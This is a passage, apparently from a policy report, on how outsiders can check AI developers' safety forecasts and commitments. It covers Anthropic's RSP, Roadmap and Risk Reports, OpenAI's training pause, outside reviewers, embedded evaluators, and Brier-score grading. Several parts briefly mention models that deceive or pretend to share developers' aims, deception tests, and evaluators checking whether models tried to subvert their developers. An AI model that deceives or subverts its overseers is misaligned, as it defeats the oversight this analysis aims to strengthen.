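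The same estimates can be used to calculate how long an if-then commitment would delay a developer. On the original estimates, a developer that had pledged to wait for the test would have a 20 per cent chance of having to wait, and the average wait, including cases with no wait, would be about three months. If the capability is expected a year earlier, the chance rises to 51 per cent and the average wait to nine months. The longer expected delay makes an escape clause more tempting to the developer.

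The dates are probably not independent, because faster AI could also speed up safety research. If faster AI brings the whole safety schedule forward by a year too, the forecast's chance goes back to 80 per cent. A close link between the dates can raise the chance further. In the original example, if the test came early whenever the capability came early, and late whenever the capability came late, the test would always be ready in time and the chance would be 100 per cent.

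But the link helps only if the test is already expected before the capability. If the capability moves up a year and the test does not, the chance that the test comes first is 40 per cent with the dates linked this tightly, compared with 49 per cent if they are independent, because the link removes the cases in which the test happens to come early and the capability late. People who argue that AI will also accelerate safety research therefore need to show that it will do so enough for the test to come first.

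Better language models will probably help with some safeguards much more than others. Anthropic met its goal for an automated system that finds jailbreaks more than two months early, and says the system did in 24 to 48 hours what took outside participants weeks or months. On the same day, it added the physical security of data centres to its Roadmap. Physical security depends partly on construction, which a better language model can't speed up nearly as much.

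### Whether capabilities have come sooner than expected

Recent experience suggests that a one-year shift is a serious possibility. In September 2024, Karnofsky wrote that even the best models did not seem close to his tripwire for weapons advice. By February 2026, Anthropic was saying that its most powerful models could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use such weapons. The two descriptions differ, since significant help may still leave a novice with a poor chance of success, and Karnofsky had not given a date. Still, it would have been a mistake to infer from his statement that there were several years to prepare.

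In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its then-current threshold for automating entry-level AI research work. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Nine months later, it told the US securities regulator that it had met the policy's newer threshold for automated research.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the broader claim that models have met or nearly met all the conditions for a pause that people might have written in 2020, such as a model that appears deceptive or pretends to share its developers' aims. It concludes that companies should pause, as they would have promised to. This is weak evidence about forecasting, because nobody wrote the conditions down in 2020 and it is easy to choose conditions that fit in hindsight. The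 post usefully suggests asking what we would have said before we got used to the current models.

These cases all point in the same direction, but they are not a systematic record, which would need forecasts with dates and probabilities. In the worked example, an error of one year was enough to reduce the chance of success from likely to about even.

### What Anthropic expects by early 2027

Anthropic's forecast about automated research, mentioned earlier, is a real case of "X by Y", where X is completing most of its Roadmap goals and Y is AI that could do or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

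Anthropic says it is plausible that Y will come "as soon as early 2027". This is the earliest date it takes seriously rather than its best guess, and "plausible" doesn't specify a probability. If 2027 passes without such systems, that wouldn't show the date was implausible. The forecast about the goals can turn out to be wrong, but its deadline is ambiguous because "by that point" could mean early 2027 or whenever the capability arrives. On the second reading, if the capability didn't arrive until 2031, Anthropic would have about four more years to meet the goals.

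It is also unclear which goals count. Anthropic lists examples after the forecast, but has not kept the list consistent with its updates on the same page.

| Example in the forecast | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| "Moonshot" security research projects | Broadly achieved, according to Anthropic |
| World-class internal red-teaming (attacking its own safeguards) | Completed and removed from the current goals |
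| Automated attack investigations | Open, due 1 January 2027 |
| Roadmap for policymakers | Completed in July 2026 and since replaced |
| "Eyes on everything" monitoring | Open, due 1 January 2027 |
| Alignment audits and other measures to uphold Claude's Constitution | Goal retired in its current form |

Claude's Constitution is Anthropic's public document on how its models should behave. The company retired the goal while it reconsiders which alignment goals are most effective, but it still expects to complete this work. It may well continue many of the audits, but a reader who saw only the forecast would not know that the goal had been retired.

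Excluding the retired goal, Anthropic says it has finished three of the five examples, which already counts as "most". But the forecast refers to the goals "listed above", and the page now lists five current goals, all unfinished. Anthropic could complete most of these by publishing two policy papers and finishing one monitoring system. The largest of the five, a broad programme of security improvements, is not due until 1 July 2027, several months after the earliest date Anthropic thinks the capability could plausibly arrive.

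In May 2026, Anthropic also doubted that isolated networks, a strong safeguard, would be feasible within the next one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". By October it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future, so its outlook may have improved.

The capability may already have arrived. The Roadmap describes it in nearly the same words as the RSP's threshold for automated research, and Anthropic said in its filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met that threshold. If meeting the threshold counts as the capability's arrival, the forecast came due about three weeks after the October update, when two of the listed examples were still open. If the capability means systems that can do the work now, the forecast may not be due yet, because Anthropic based its determination on what it expected from future models. Both readings are reasonable, and Anthropic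 should say which one it intended.

### How these forecasts escape testing

When a developer forecasts that safeguards will be ready before a capability arrives, redefining the capability can let it avoid ever admitting that the forecast failed, even if it didn't intend that. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP described the automated research threshold partly in terms of AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this was ambiguous, and in April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not merely doubling researchers' productivity.

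In an example from Anthropic, a year of ordinary progress triples both computing power and the efficiency of algorithms, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of such gains in one year, an 81-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve that.

Anthropic revised the threshold again in July 2026. It decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors slowed progress so that the overall rate stayed constant. It explained that the threshold, which has been difficult to define, is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.

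Both changes settled an open question by making the capability threshold harder to meet, which allows more time to put the safeguards in place. I see no reason to suspect the motive, since Anthropic declared the threshold met only four months later.

Changing a threshold affects the forecast in the same way whatever the motive, so a developer that does so should also report its models' results under the old wording for a while.

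Two documents can also define the same capability differently. In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote the RSP's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons so that a model now meets it if it could stand in for one of a small number of leading specialists. In October, its Roadmap still described help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". A model might meet one definition before the other, and a reader would not know which one set the deadline.

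Even when the definition is stable, the developer may be the only one who can declare that Y has arrived. The automated research threshold is met "if we determine" that it is, and a company under commercial pressure has reasons to delay that decision. Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4.6 suggests a partial remedy. Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that a model had crossed the older threshold, so it had promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published one for Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, because the promise made the report due without anyone having to declare that Y had arrived.

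The promised safeguard can also be defined too loosely. Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved "the substantive components" of one "moonshot" project, a mock secure research environment, though it had not focused on physical security controls to match. That may be a fair judgement, but the project's name is so vague that a critic would have little basis for disputing it. The red-teaming goal was better in this respect because Anthropic could have visibly lost the comparison with outside bug hunters.

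### The sixfold buffer

A developer can keep some commitments only if it forecasts well. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) included a buffer so that if a model passed its tests, a model with six times as much effective compute should still fall short of a dangerous level of capability. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. Developers want a buffer like this because models keep improving between rounds of tests.

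This depends on a forecast, although it sounds like a commitment to test models in a certain way. To know that the margin is sixfold, someone has to predict what a much larger model will be able to do before that model exists.

In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that it could not make confident predictions of this kind with its techniques. It had relied on observations and rough predictions instead. It thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later. The new version of the policy called only for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect test results.

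A fixed buffer also gives less warning as progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a sixfold increase takes about ten months. At 81-fold a year, it takes about five. So even a perfectly measured buffer would have given half as much warning in the situation the automated research threshold describes.

Anthropic deserves credit for admitting the problem, but it had promised a measurement it did not know how to make. Readers can look for similar problems elsewhere by asking what a developer would need to know about the future to keep its promises.

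### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic no longer pledges to pause unilaterally whenever its safeguards fall behind. In Appendix A of the current RSP, it makes narrower if-then commitments that depend on its competitors as well as its own models. Two of these can require a delay. One is the commitment to match competitors with strong safety measures, described earlier. The other applies when Anthropic has developed or will imminently develop a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated research threshold. Under this commitment, Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

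Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor can't make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic described this same situation when it explained why it could not promise to act alone. In such a race, Appendix A does not require any delay, and Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

METR's escape clause reverses the burden of proof in Appendix A. A developer that can't tell what its rivals are doing stays bound by its pledge under METR's clause, because it has no grounds for invoking the exception. Appendix A leaves the same developer free to continue, because it lacks the evidence that would trigger the commitment. Anthropic expects to lack that evidence in many cases, so the difference could determine whether it is free to continue.

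The RSP does keep some of the openness that METR demanded. If Anthropic determines that the risk from the whole industry's systems is high, but goes ahead partly because its own systems add little to it, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. These rules don't require Anthropic to wait, but they would give critics its reasons in writing.

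Appendix A also depends on forecasts, because "imminently" and "soon" refer to models that don't exist yet. After the November filing, someone could argue that Anthropic was about to develop a highly capable model, since Anthropic itself expected to. Whether it then had to delay would depend on what it knew about its competitors, which outsiders can't easily find out.

### OpenAI's condition for resuming training

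When OpenAI paused training in September 2026, it said it would resume only when it was confident additional safeguards were in place. OpenAI can keep this commitment by waiting, so it does not have to predict when a capability will arrive.

The condition is weak because it depends on OpenAI's own confidence, and because "additional" could mean one new filter or a complete redesign. If OpenAI later released a model that it had trained after the pause, outsiders would know that training had resumed, but not whether OpenAI had been confident in its safeguards at the time. Showing a breach would require evidence that OpenAI had added nothing, or that the people who made the decision to resume doubted that the safeguards were ready.

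OpenAI could make the pledge much easier to check by publicly listing the new safeguards before it restarts, along with the failures each one is meant to prevent and its test results. A safety case for training, which OpenAI wrote about in its post that month, could serve the same purpose.

### A clause with a forecast and a fallback

The invented developer could rewrite its sentence about deception tests like this:

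> We think there is a 70 per cent chance that a reliable deception test will exist before our models can do a month of research alone. We will call the test reliable if, in a blind trial run by a named outside evaluator, it catches at least 95 of 100 deceptive models and wrongly accuses no more than 5 of 100 honest ones. We will treat our models as able to do a month of research alone if they complete at least half of the evaluator's 20 projects, each a month long, or if we cannot satisfy the evaluator that they would fail. If the capability arrives first, we will announce it within seven days. Until the test then passes its trial, we will not train a more capable model, and a person will approve each step of any research our models do. If we change a definition, we will also report results under the old one. If we go ahead without the test because of a competitor, we will first tell the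 public, our board and the government that we are doing so and that we consider it unsafe.

The opening sentence is a forecast that readers can check against what happens, and the rest are commitments that the developer can keep even if the forecast is wrong. The numbers are illustrative, and experts would dispute them. In particular, models deliberately trained to deceive may be easier to catch than models that learned to deceive on their own.

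The clause would also give the developer, by its own estimate, up to a 30 per cent chance of having to stop training more capable models for an unknown length of time. If it isn't willing to accept that risk, it should publish the forecast alone and admit that it has no fallback.

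## Which statements outsiders can check

How easily outsiders can check a developer's statement depends on where the evidence will be and who decides whether the statement came true or was kept. Commitments can seem easier to check than forecasts because a commitment says what the developer will do, often by a certain date, while a forecast may depend on a whole field of research and take years to come true or fail. But some forecasts are easier to check than some commitments. For example, anyone can check a forecast of rain by looking outside, while a friend's promise to keep a secret is very hard to check.

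### Four combinations

Developers have made some forecasts and commitments for which the evidence is public, and other forecasts and commitments for which it exists only inside the company.

| | Evidence in public | Evidence inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Anthropic expects to publish a policy proposal on embedded evaluators by 15 December 2026 | OpenAI expected to have an automated research intern by September 2026 |
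| Commitment | Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Anthropic will share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees |

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside an AI company. The forecast about the proposal comes from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, where Anthropic says it hopes and expects to meet its targets "on time or ahead of schedule". Anyone can look for the proposal on 16 December. But the same forecast also covers the security improvements due in July 2027, and readers will depend mostly on Anthropic's own account of those.

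Who decides whether a condition has been met also matters, because a developer can make the condition depend on its own judgement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires outside review of some Risk Reports that cover "highly capable" models, and Anthropic decides which models qualify. An outsider with strong evidence that a model qualified could argue that Anthropic had judged badly, but couldn't show that the condition for a review had been met.

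### The dates of the Risk Reports

Readers can use publication dates to check whether Anthropic keeps the promised interval between Risk Reports. Anthropic announced version 3 of the RSP on 24 February 2026 and published the first report under it that month. The second came out on 14 August, the same day as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Between the two, Anthropic issued its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model Claude Mythos Preview. That update does not count towards the interval, because the RSP treats analyses of single models separately.

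| Document | Date | Risk Report? |
|---|---|---|
| First Risk Report | February 2026 | Yes |
| Update on Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | No |
| Second Risk Report | 14 August 2026 | Yes |
| Third Risk Report | Due by 14 February 2027 | Yes |

If the first report came out on the day of the announcement, the gap was 171 days, and Anthropic kept its commitment with ten days to spare. Outsiders will be able to establish a breach without Anthropic's help if there is no third report by 15 February 2027.

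Readers can also check Anthropic's commitment, in the same report, that each Risk Report will cover the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The August report covers the period to 15 July, 30 days before it was published.

Anthropic has also missed a testing deadline that outsiders could not have checked. An early version of the RSP called for the company to test its models every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late. Outsiders can see when a Risk Report is published, but only people inside the company knew when the tests had finished.

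This may be a reason to write reporting intervals into law. In its June 2026 proposals for legislation, Anthropic (2026) recommended that developers publish a risk report at least every six months. A regulator could enforce that rule without access to the company, but a developer could satisfy it with a punctual report that left out the worst news.

### The 200 employees

Outsiders cannot check how many people at Anthropic have read an unredacted Risk Report. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to share these reports with all its regular-clearance staff. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, and gives the rest of its regular-clearance staff a version with minimal redactions. It explained that some information was important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to circulate so widely, especially as the company grew.

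The reason for the change is sensible, but the change made the commitment harder to check, even for employees. Under the old wording, any regular-clearance employee who had not received the unredacted report would have known that Anthropic had broken the commitment. Under the new wording, Anthropic can keep the commitment without including that employee, so someone would have to see the whole distribution list to check it.

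Outsiders can't see the unredacted versions of Anthropic's reports, but Anthropic notes that employees who can may object if they think the public version leaves out too much. These employees would be useful witnesses, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives staff some protection if they speak up. They can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on such reports. This safeguard also depends on Anthropic's promise not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI's 2023 pledge to use a fifth of the computing power it had then secured for alignment research was similarly hard for outsiders to check, because the evidence was in the company's own accounts.

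Sometimes even the company lacks the evidence to check a statement. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off blocking also switched off logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer.

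Anthropic's first Risk Report did not consider these platforms. The company later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it changed its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low" and said that "other, similar issues unknown to us" were more likely. If an outsider had asked Anthropic in February whether its classifiers were running everywhere they should be, the company might have honestly given a wrong answer.

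Outsiders occasionally know about a problem before the company does. In April 2026, someone outside Anthropic told the company about a separate problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's systems and had used models outside their assigned work. This access had been possible for several weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip.

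### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, which implied a forecast that such a system would exist by then. On 6 September, OpenAI announced that the system existed. *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the research priorities.

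OpenAI relied on its own measurements of the performance of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps). Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that over half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. Outsiders could read the definition and the figures, but to check them they would have needed the tasks, the agents' transcripts and a record of what the humans did when they stepped in.

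OpenAI's published numbers do not settle whether it built an intern. Frequent intervention is compatible with success, because human interns also need help and OpenAI's definition allows for human direction. But an intervention could be a one-word answer or the idea that made the project work. OpenAI also wrote the definition, ran the measurements and declared the result, and it had an obvious interest in announcing a success on time.

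A company may also lack a good way to measure its own models. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic described an unreleased model called Model 2. Axios quoted Anthropic as saying it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Outsiders were in a worse position, because Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 and they couldn't run their own tests. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz went through the report's claims about misalignment one by one and found many of them hard to evaluate as an outsider. He was still grateful for the report because it contained a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that Anthropic did not have to disclose.

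### The White House commitments

The most systematic attempt to check AI companies' promises from the outside concerns the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained in 2023. Seven companies signed in July of that year, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. There were eight commitments:

1. to test models by attacking them, both internally and with outside help;
2. to share information about risks with governments and other companies;
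3. to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
4. to reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
5. to develop ways of identifying AI-generated content;
6. to report publicly on models' capabilities, limits and safety;
7. to prioritise research on risks to society;
8. to support work on society's greatest challenges, such as climate change.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies. The commitments did not specify how much a company had to do, so the researchers turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For example, they split the seventh commitment into four indicators: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

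The researchers scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, for a total of 480 scores. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its published documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. The researchers read blog posts, technical papers, safety frameworks and product policies that the companies had released by the end of 2024. They also searched for more documents with an AI search service and checked the ones it found. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses, partly so that each company would control its own score by deciding what to publish.

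OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent (equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13.3 per cent (4 indicators). The average was 53 per cent. The top six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each scored at least 60 per cent. On six of the eight commitments at least one company got full marks, and on five at least one company scored zero.

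Companies scored by far the lowest on the commitment to protect model weights, averaging 17 per cent. It had three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on all three, so the other five must have averaged a little over 50 per cent.

Some of the low scores have mitigating explanations. Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that several companies that scored zero on weight security largely did not develop models, and they recommend that commitments fit each company's business. The July 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available, and the September version only to models more powerful than the company's own best model. A company that built no such model arguably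 had little to do under them.

### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers did not find enough public evidence of compliance, which is different from finding a breach. Only the sixth commitment required companies to report publicly. A company might guard its weights very well and say nothing about it for fear of helping thieves, and it may not be free to reveal what it has told a government in confidence.

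How much we should read into silence depends on how likely a company would be to speak if it had kept its word. Suppose we think there is a 70 per cent chance that a company protects its weights as promised. Suppose also that companies that keep this promise publish good evidence of it 40 per cent of the time, and that companies that break it never do. If we search and find nothing, the chance that the company kept its promise is

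(0.7 × 0.6) ÷ (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.58, or 58 per cent.

Finding nothing should make us more suspicious, but the company still probably kept its promise. A programme that rewards people for finding weaknesses is different because it hardly works unless people hear about it. If 95 per cent of the companies that run one publish the details, finding nothing lowers the chance that the company runs one from 70 per cent to about 10. If a company promised to publish something, a thorough search that finds nothing comes close to proving a breach, because the document itself is what the company promised.

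A score of 1 doesn't prove good conduct either, because the evidence is companies' own statements. Nor does it show whether the company would have done the same without a commitment. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and suggest that companies publish a report on their actions after six months. Anthropic (2026) maintains a page on how it is meeting its voluntary commitments, last updated in July. A page like that discloses what the company says it has done, but readers still have to trust the company's account.

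### The two outside reviews in the RSP

Anthropic's RSP provides for two kinds of outside review. One, a roughly annual third-party check, covers the company's procedures but not their results. A reviewer could quickly settle the question of the 200 employees by looking at the distribution list, and could check whether the board had received its quarterly updates.

The commitment to hire a reviewer is hard to check. The RSP doesn't require Anthropic to publish the findings or even to announce that the review has taken place, and "approximately" annual is a loose deadline. Anthropic could easily fix this by publishing the reviewer's name, the date of the review and which procedures passed or failed.

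In the other review, outside reviewers comment on a Risk Report's reasoning, evidence and redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish what they find. Anthropic must arrange this review only if the report covers a highly capable model and is "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether its conclusions are right. Anthropic's executives, its board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether a report meets that description. The Trust can also request a review on its own initiative, but The Next Web noted that the Trust had not done so for the August report.

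The redaction condition makes some sense, because if Anthropic publishes enough of the report, any expert can review it without an invitation. But a report can mislead readers even if nothing is redacted. METR (2026) reviewed one section of the February report and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Readers without the original answers would have had little chance of noticing.

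METR thought the section on automated research in Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. It criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed in the end because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field of research. METR had access to confidential material, but the evidence that persuaded it was largely public. METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

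The policy did not require METR's review, since Anthropic had not judged the model highly capable. It may require review of the next report, because Anthropic told the US securities regulator in November that it had met the threshold for automated research. Under Anthropic's threshold table, Risk Reports at that level will be subject to external review, with no mention of redactions. But the table is only a summary, and under the detailed rules the requirement depends on how much is redacted. Anthropic could therefore argue that a lightly redacted report doesn't need review, though it would be better to commission one anyway.

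### Who is available to review

Williams and Freund complained that Anthropic would "effectively be grading its own homework", because it faces independent review only under narrow conditions. They report Anthropic's reply that broader review isn't feasible yet because no well-established organisations exist to do it. They answered that Anthropic could help such organisations develop, for instance by committing to work with them. In the RSP, Anthropic calls external review an experiment.

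Anthropic's decision not to promise regular reviews of every section is easier to defend than its decision to limit the review requirement so tightly. The company already had some experience of outside review, because METR had reviewed a pilot risk report that Anthropic (2025) produced on its model Claude Opus 4. But METR appears in nearly every example of outside review at Anthropic, which suggests that qualified reviewers are scarce. If Anthropic had promised to pay for several reviews a year, without committing to a particular organisation, other groups would have had a reason to hire the necessary people.

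For the August report, Anthropic also used an AI reviewer, giving a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal documents and messages and asking it to look for omissions. The model's review described the section on misalignment as largely faithful but criticized the full redaction of an incident that was especially informative about whether Anthropic's models were aligned. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. This kind of review can't replace outside review, because Anthropic trained the reviewer, which was closely related to the models under assessment.

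### The embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. These evaluators could check many statements whose evidence stays inside the company. By late November, Anthropic had carried out much of its pledge and OpenAI a smaller part.

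On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had joined it as embedded evaluators. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the evaluators have roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, except for a few categories such as customer data, privileged legal exchanges and model design. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR's terms at Anthropic differ from Apollo's at OpenAI in ways that matter to readers of their findings.

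| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Close to that of internal risk staff, with listed exceptions | Selected models, data, records and monitoring systems, and staff who can explain them |
| What the company can cut | Material in narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
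| What the evaluators can say about cuts | That they were excessive | How they affect the conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the arrangement did not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. That seems right, since assessors receive "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, which six companies signed on 29 September. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that the accord commits companies only to working with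 an independent external auditor or evaluator. The agreements can therefore satisfy the accord while falling short of Altman's pledge.

Evaluators' right to publish was in dispute until shortly before Anthropic's announcement. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks as saying that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Readers therefore have reason to look for the publication terms in each evaluator's report, because an evaluator described as "embedded" may not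 have the freedom to publish that METR has.

An evaluator's independence also depends on its financial ties to the developer. Anthropic's first choice, named in September, was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The RSP similarly requires reviewers of Risk Reports to have no conflicts of interest with Anthropic. That rule doesn't cover embedded evaluators, but Faculty would be a doubtful choice under it. METR is a better choice, although it also works with OpenAI, and one measure discussed in the talks would have barred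 evaluators from working at two companies at once. That measure would protect trade secrets but make suitable evaluators even scarcer.

Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that one wrote on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes that account, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But if employees believe the account, they will tell evaluators less, whatever the contract allows.

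Even with full access and candid staff, evaluators will find some statements much easier to check than others. They can confirm from records that a company ran a test, but it is harder to say what the test shows about a model's future behaviour. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that results often reveal little beyond the specific settings of the test. Apollo's assignment at OpenAI includes both kinds of question. Apollo will examine whether models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use, and any such attempts may have left records. It will also examine whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable, which depends partly on attempts that nobody has seen yet.

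## Grading a developer's forecasts

We can't learn much about a forecaster from one failed forecast. A forecaster who repeatedly gives events a 70 per cent chance should be wrong about three times in ten, and if she is never wrong, her numbers were too low. To judge a developer's forecasts, we have to collect a set of them, note how confident the company was in each, and compare them with what happened. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap offers a rare chance to try this, because the company stated its confidence for some of its goals and had closed seven of them by late November 2026.

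### The Brier score and calibration

To grade a forecast, the grader pins down its exact wording and date, turns the stated confidence into a probability, names who will decide whether the forecast came true, and calculates a score once the date has passed.

The usual score for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier, a meteorologist who proposed it in 1950. It is the mean squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

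Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] ÷ n

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and n is the number of forecasts. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Anyone can score 0.25 by saying "50 per cent" every time, so a forecaster who does no better has given us no useful information.

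Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome penalises confident mistakes heavily. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Squaring also means forecasters do best by saying what they believe. Suppose a manager thinks a project has a 70 per cent chance of finishing on time. If she says so, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90 per cent to please her boss, she can expect 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

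A forecaster is calibrated if the things she gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. Calibration isn't enough to make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from her forecasts which days to take an umbrella.

### Fixing the terms in advance

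The original wording of Anthropic's goals is fairly easy to establish. *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) keeps the old text and target date of every goal that the company has completed or meaningfully changed. It is still useful for readers to save their own copies. In the spring and early summer of 2026, the main text of Anthropic's Roadmap gave 15 September as the deadline for a security project, although the list of updates on the same page gave 30 September. Anthropic corrected the typo on 29 July, and the archived version has only the right date. Anthropic finished the project on 30 September, so someone who had noted the 15 September deadline would have marked it 15 days late.

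Anthropic uses the phrases "highly confident", "high confidence" and "moderate confidence" without giving numbers, so turning them into probabilities takes some guesswork. The calculations below set "highly confident" at 0.95, "high confidence" at 0.85 and "moderate confidence" at 0.65. This report's author chose these values, and other people would choose differently.

Anthropic grades its own goals, which its Responsible Scaling Policy describes as ones "against which we will openly grade our progress." An internal audit team that didn't answer to the people responsible for a goal would be more independent, but few developers describe such a role. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks and gave seven of them a zero on internal audit involvement. It also found that discretionary wording limits what regulators can verify.

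It would be better still for someone outside the company to grade the forecasts. METR noticed the miscounted survey answer in Anthropic's first Risk Report, and in its updated review it had no issues with how the company presented its evidence. Nobody outside Anthropic has reviewed the company's grades for its Roadmap goals in the same way.

### Every goal since February 2026

The table gives each goal's original target date and its status on 24 November 2026. It lists the two "moonshot" security projects that Anthropic chose in April as separate goals.

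| Goal | Original target | Stated confidence | Changes | Result, by Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three moonshot projects | 1 April 2026 | Highly confident | None | Met; two projects started |
| Internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Highly confident | None | Met on 29 March |
| Mock secure research environment, Phase 1 | 15 May 2026 | None | Moved on 5 May to 30 September | Broadly met, without matching physical security |
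| Prototype of "provable inference" | 30 September 2026 | None | Renamed "inference verification" in October | Met |
| Roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | None | None significant | Met by the Advanced AI Framework |
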